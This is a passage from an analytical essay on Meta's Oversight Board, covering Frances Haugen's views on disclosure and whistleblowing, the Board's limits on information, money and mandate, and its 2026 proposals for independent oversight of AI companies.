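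Haugen argued for compulsory disclosure in a talk at Cambridge in May 2022, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Frances Haugen* (2022). Anyone can buy a car and crash it to find out how safe it is. If children living downwind of an oil well fell ill, investigators would test the air, soil and water before asking the oil company to explain. Outsiders could not run tests like these on Facebook, and could easily miss important facts, such as where its moderators worked. She said the company had kept its Ukrainian-language moderators in Russia until about 2021, despite repeated warnings.

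At Cambridge she also praised the Digital Services Act, on which the European Union had just reached political agreement, as the most significant internet regulation in about 25 years. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. Haugen had asked the British committee for similar measures.

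Haugen did not spell out why she agreed to brief a body that she thought might have no purpose, but her testimony suggests an answer. She told the committee that the Board had a great opportunity to "experiment with its bounds". She had already taken her evidence to the SEC, Congress and the press, so she probably saw the Board as one more outlet for it, not as a substitute for a regulator. Giving the Board information was consistent with thinking it weak, since it was weak largely because it lacked information. At Cambridge she defined a lie as a statement meant to deceive, unlike a "mistruth", which could come from ignorance. If she used "lie" in the same way in October 2021, she believed the Board had been deliberately deceived, which would also help to explain why she was willing to meet it.

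### Information

In 2021, relying on Facebook for information hurt the Board more than relying on it for money. Even members with complete job security can reach the wrong conclusion if the company leaves out an important fact. The Board did not know that Facebook had not reviewed most flagged posts from listed users until journalists with leaked documents reported it.

The Board also could not penalize the company for withholding information, such as the names on the cross-check lists. By contrast, Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in 2023, allows the communications regulator Ofcom to demand information from a platform and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't comply.

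The Board's questions did reveal much that nobody outside the company knew, and it could embarrass Facebook by publishing a list of the questions it refused to answer. But both methods depended on the Board knowing what to ask. Haugen's alternative was to let far more people examine the data. With thousands of researchers studying it, no single overseer would have to think of every question. She told the British committee that outsiders downloaded and analysed Google's search results every day, so Google had its engineers explain their work in public. Twitter released about a tenth of its public tweets, and researchers used them to find covert propaganda networks. "Because Twitter knows someone is watching, it behaves better," she said.

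Haugen said at Cambridge that, after her leak, Facebook restricted its internal safety research so that only safety staff could read it. If so, the restriction made another leak like the one that alerted the Board less likely.

### Money

Facebook set up the Board's trust so that the company could not take its money back to punish a ruling. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that the company "could not fire us for decisions it did not like." The Board's behaviour in 2021 supports their claim. It overturned Facebook in most of the cases it decided and publicly accused the company of withholding information.

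Most of those rulings cost Facebook almost nothing, however, because restoring one photograph doesn't affect revenue. A dispute over something expensive, such as hiring thousands of reviewers or rebuilding the feed, would test the Board's financial independence much better, but the Board could only give advice on such matters.

The trust also protects only the money already in it. When that runs low, the Board needs the company to pay again, and Board members know this when they write their decisions. Facebook could have solved this problem with an endowment. To spend $26 million a year indefinitely at a 4 percent annual draw, the trust would have needed about $650 million, which is five times what Facebook first put in and about six days of the company's 2021 profit.

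In 2026 the Board's funding came into doubt. In March, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The next month, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding it after 2028. Its unnamed sources said Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The two sides were negotiating a compromise but also considering a split, in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

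In late May Meta promised more money, which Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* would secure the Board's operations through 2028. Carozza added that the company would continue to refer cases and respond to recommendations. Tolomia (2026) noted in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta did not disclose the amount. Reuters put it at $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is half of what the original trust could spend in a year, although Carozza called the money a "top-up", which implies that the trust still had other funds.

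Social Media Today treated the announcement as a reprieve, because Meta had been considering whether to abandon the Board. The reprieve was limited, since Meta's promise runs only through 2028, which is consistent with Platformer's earlier report that funding might end after that year. But the cuts do not seem to have silenced the Board. MediaPost noted that it had recently criticised Meta's approach to content moderation and fact-checking.

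### Mandate

Meta also has a large say in what the Board may judge. In 2021, the Board could order Facebook to remove an inflammatory post, but not to stop promoting similar ones. Alan Rusbridger, a Board member and former editor of the Guardian, told a House of Lords committee in March that year that he felt sure the Board would at some point ask to see Facebook's algorithm, though he wondered whether its members would understand it.

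A member of the British committee asked Haugen whether a regulator should inspect an algorithm's code or its output. She favored the output. Facebook ran many algorithms at once, she said, some of which amplified posts while others suppressed them, and the important question was what different groups of people ended up seeing. She said Facebook could produce figures on these groups immediately, because she had founded the project that sorted users into them. On this view, Board members needed the authority to demand those figures, and Rusbridger need not have worried about whether they could read code.

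The Board's mandate expanded when it won the right to hear more kinds of appeal, and it could use a case about one post to ask about the design of the whole platform, as it did in the Trump case. But it needed the company's cooperation for both. It could write a policy advisory opinion only when Meta requested one, and Platformer's sources said that Meta's requests and case referrals had slowed by 2026.

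The Board had also taken formal steps towards serving other companies, but Meta had so far declined to move the process forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which summarised a report by Engadget. At the time, Meta was cutting the Board's funding while holding up a change that might have let it earn money from other companies.

### The objections to the meeting

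Some critics objected to Haugen meeting the Board at all. Matt Stoller, of the antitrust group American Economic Liberties Project, complained that she was lending it legitimacy. This was a real danger, because a law regulating Facebook might seem less urgent if the public believed that a serious watchdog was already questioning the company's best-known critic.

Haugen did a lot to reduce this danger. She accepted the invitation in the same post in which she said Facebook had lied to the Board, and two weeks later she questioned the Board's purpose in front of legislators working on a law. Few people would take that as an endorsement. Still, the Board got some benefit from her name by featuring the invitation in its annual report.

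Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies content moderation, called the meeting performative and said that the Board disclosed its meetings selectively. The first criticism has some support, since the Board publicised the invitation and then published no account of a briefing. But a private meeting can be useful, because a whistleblower facing legal risks may speak more freely if nobody publishes a transcript.

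Her complaint about selective disclosure is harder to answer. If the Board announces a meeting with a whistleblower but not its other meetings, outsiders can't tell whether she got one hour of its time while company executives got a hundred. A public log of meetings would solve this without revealing what anyone said. The European Commission, for example, publishes a list of its members' meetings with lobbyists.

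### What the Board could do without legal powers

The Board's defenders start with its case decisions, which Meta has promised to obey. Aswad and colleagues wrote that the company had kept this promise. Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), wrote in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions by July 2026. The Board publishes its reasons, so other users can see how it applied a rule and critics can point out its mistakes.

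A government regulator could not easily take over this work. In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from ordering a platform to remove most lawful speech. Haugen instead preferred measures that applied whatever a post said, such as making users copy and paste a post to share it further once it had been shared twice. The regulator she wanted would have dealt mainly with the platform's design, leaving disputes over particular posts to the Board.

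For everything beyond individual posts, the Board relied on what Jamal Greene, a law professor and one of its co-chairs, called the "power of publicity". It had some success in autumn 2021, when Facebook made several concessions over cross-check. But publicity can make a company respond to something embarrassing only after somebody has discovered it, and the Wall Street Journal, which had the facts first, created most of the pressure. The Board added an official finding that Facebook did not contest.

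The Board's recommendations have also changed how Meta treats ordinary users. Aswad and colleagues credit them with a protocol for handling crises such as wars and riots, and with notices that tell people which rule they broke. Since early 2025, Meta has been able to waive the strike for a user's first minor violation if the user completes an educational exercise.

MediaPost and Social Media Today both reported that Meta had implemented about 75 percent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos gave the same percentage but made clear that it was the Board's own count and included recommendations that Meta had adopted only in part. Partial adoption can leave out a recommendation's main point. If it counts as agreement, Meta agreed to 81 percent of the cross-check recommendations, including the one on a second employee's approval, which it had in substance refused.

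Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, defended the Board on more practical grounds, arguing that it acted while legislators deliberated. This is true of Britain, where the bill Haugen discussed did not become law until October 2023, two years after the Board published its criticism of Facebook. It is less true of the European Union, where legislators agreed on the Digital Services Act in April 2022, more than seven months before the Board finished its detailed inquiry into cross-check. The Act did not apply to the largest platforms until August 2023, however.

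### AI companies and whistleblowers

In 2026, the Board began to recommend its model to AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos argued that law was necessary but too slow to be enough alone. They wanted AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, members who could be removed only for cause, and the power to make some binding decisions. These bodies would judge the companies by outside standards, such as human rights law, and publish their reasons. The AI company Anthropic had created a trust to hold it to its mission, but Yoshino and Lemos criticised the trust for operating in "near-total opacity".

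Their list of minimum requirements does not include a right to demand documents or inspect a company's systems, which is surprising after the cross-check affair. A body that met every requirement could still receive a misleading answer and have no way to find out.

On 1 October the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). It wrote that overseers must have a diverse membership, avoid working in isolation and be independent of the companies they oversee, according to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026). The Board only partly meets the last condition, since its members make their own decisions but Meta still funds it and limits its mandate. The letter continued an effort, begun by July at the latest, to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta, according to Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading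 AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026).

An article in Just Security proposed spreading the work of holding companies to account among oversight boards, campaign groups, academic laboratories and councils of users, all independent of governments and companies. It counted the Board as one existing layer of oversight but conceded that it was flawed because the company had created it. Having several overseers would at least reduce the damage if a company misled one of them or stopped funding it.

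Haugen put her hopes in whistleblowers rather than the Board. A week after the Board's letter, the radio programme *Here & Now* broadcast an item on her, which KUAR carried as *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), under a headline ending "to rein in AI". In 2021 she had described whistleblowing as one route among several, alongside risk assessments and compulsory disclosure, so she seems to place more weight on it now.

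The idea comes from her own experience. She told the British committee that an American bus driver who saw a danger to the public would find a number in the break room to call. When she worked on counterespionage at Facebook and saw things that worried her about national security, she had no idea where to take them, because she had lost faith in her managers. She could go to the SEC only because Facebook was publicly traded. She said she would not have had that option at a private company such as TikTok.

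Whistleblowers can reveal facts that neither a board nor a regulator would have known to ask about, but they cannot provide regular supervision because a leak depends on somebody with access deciding to take the risk. Facebook had been running cross-check for eight years by the time Haugen's documents showed the public how it worked.
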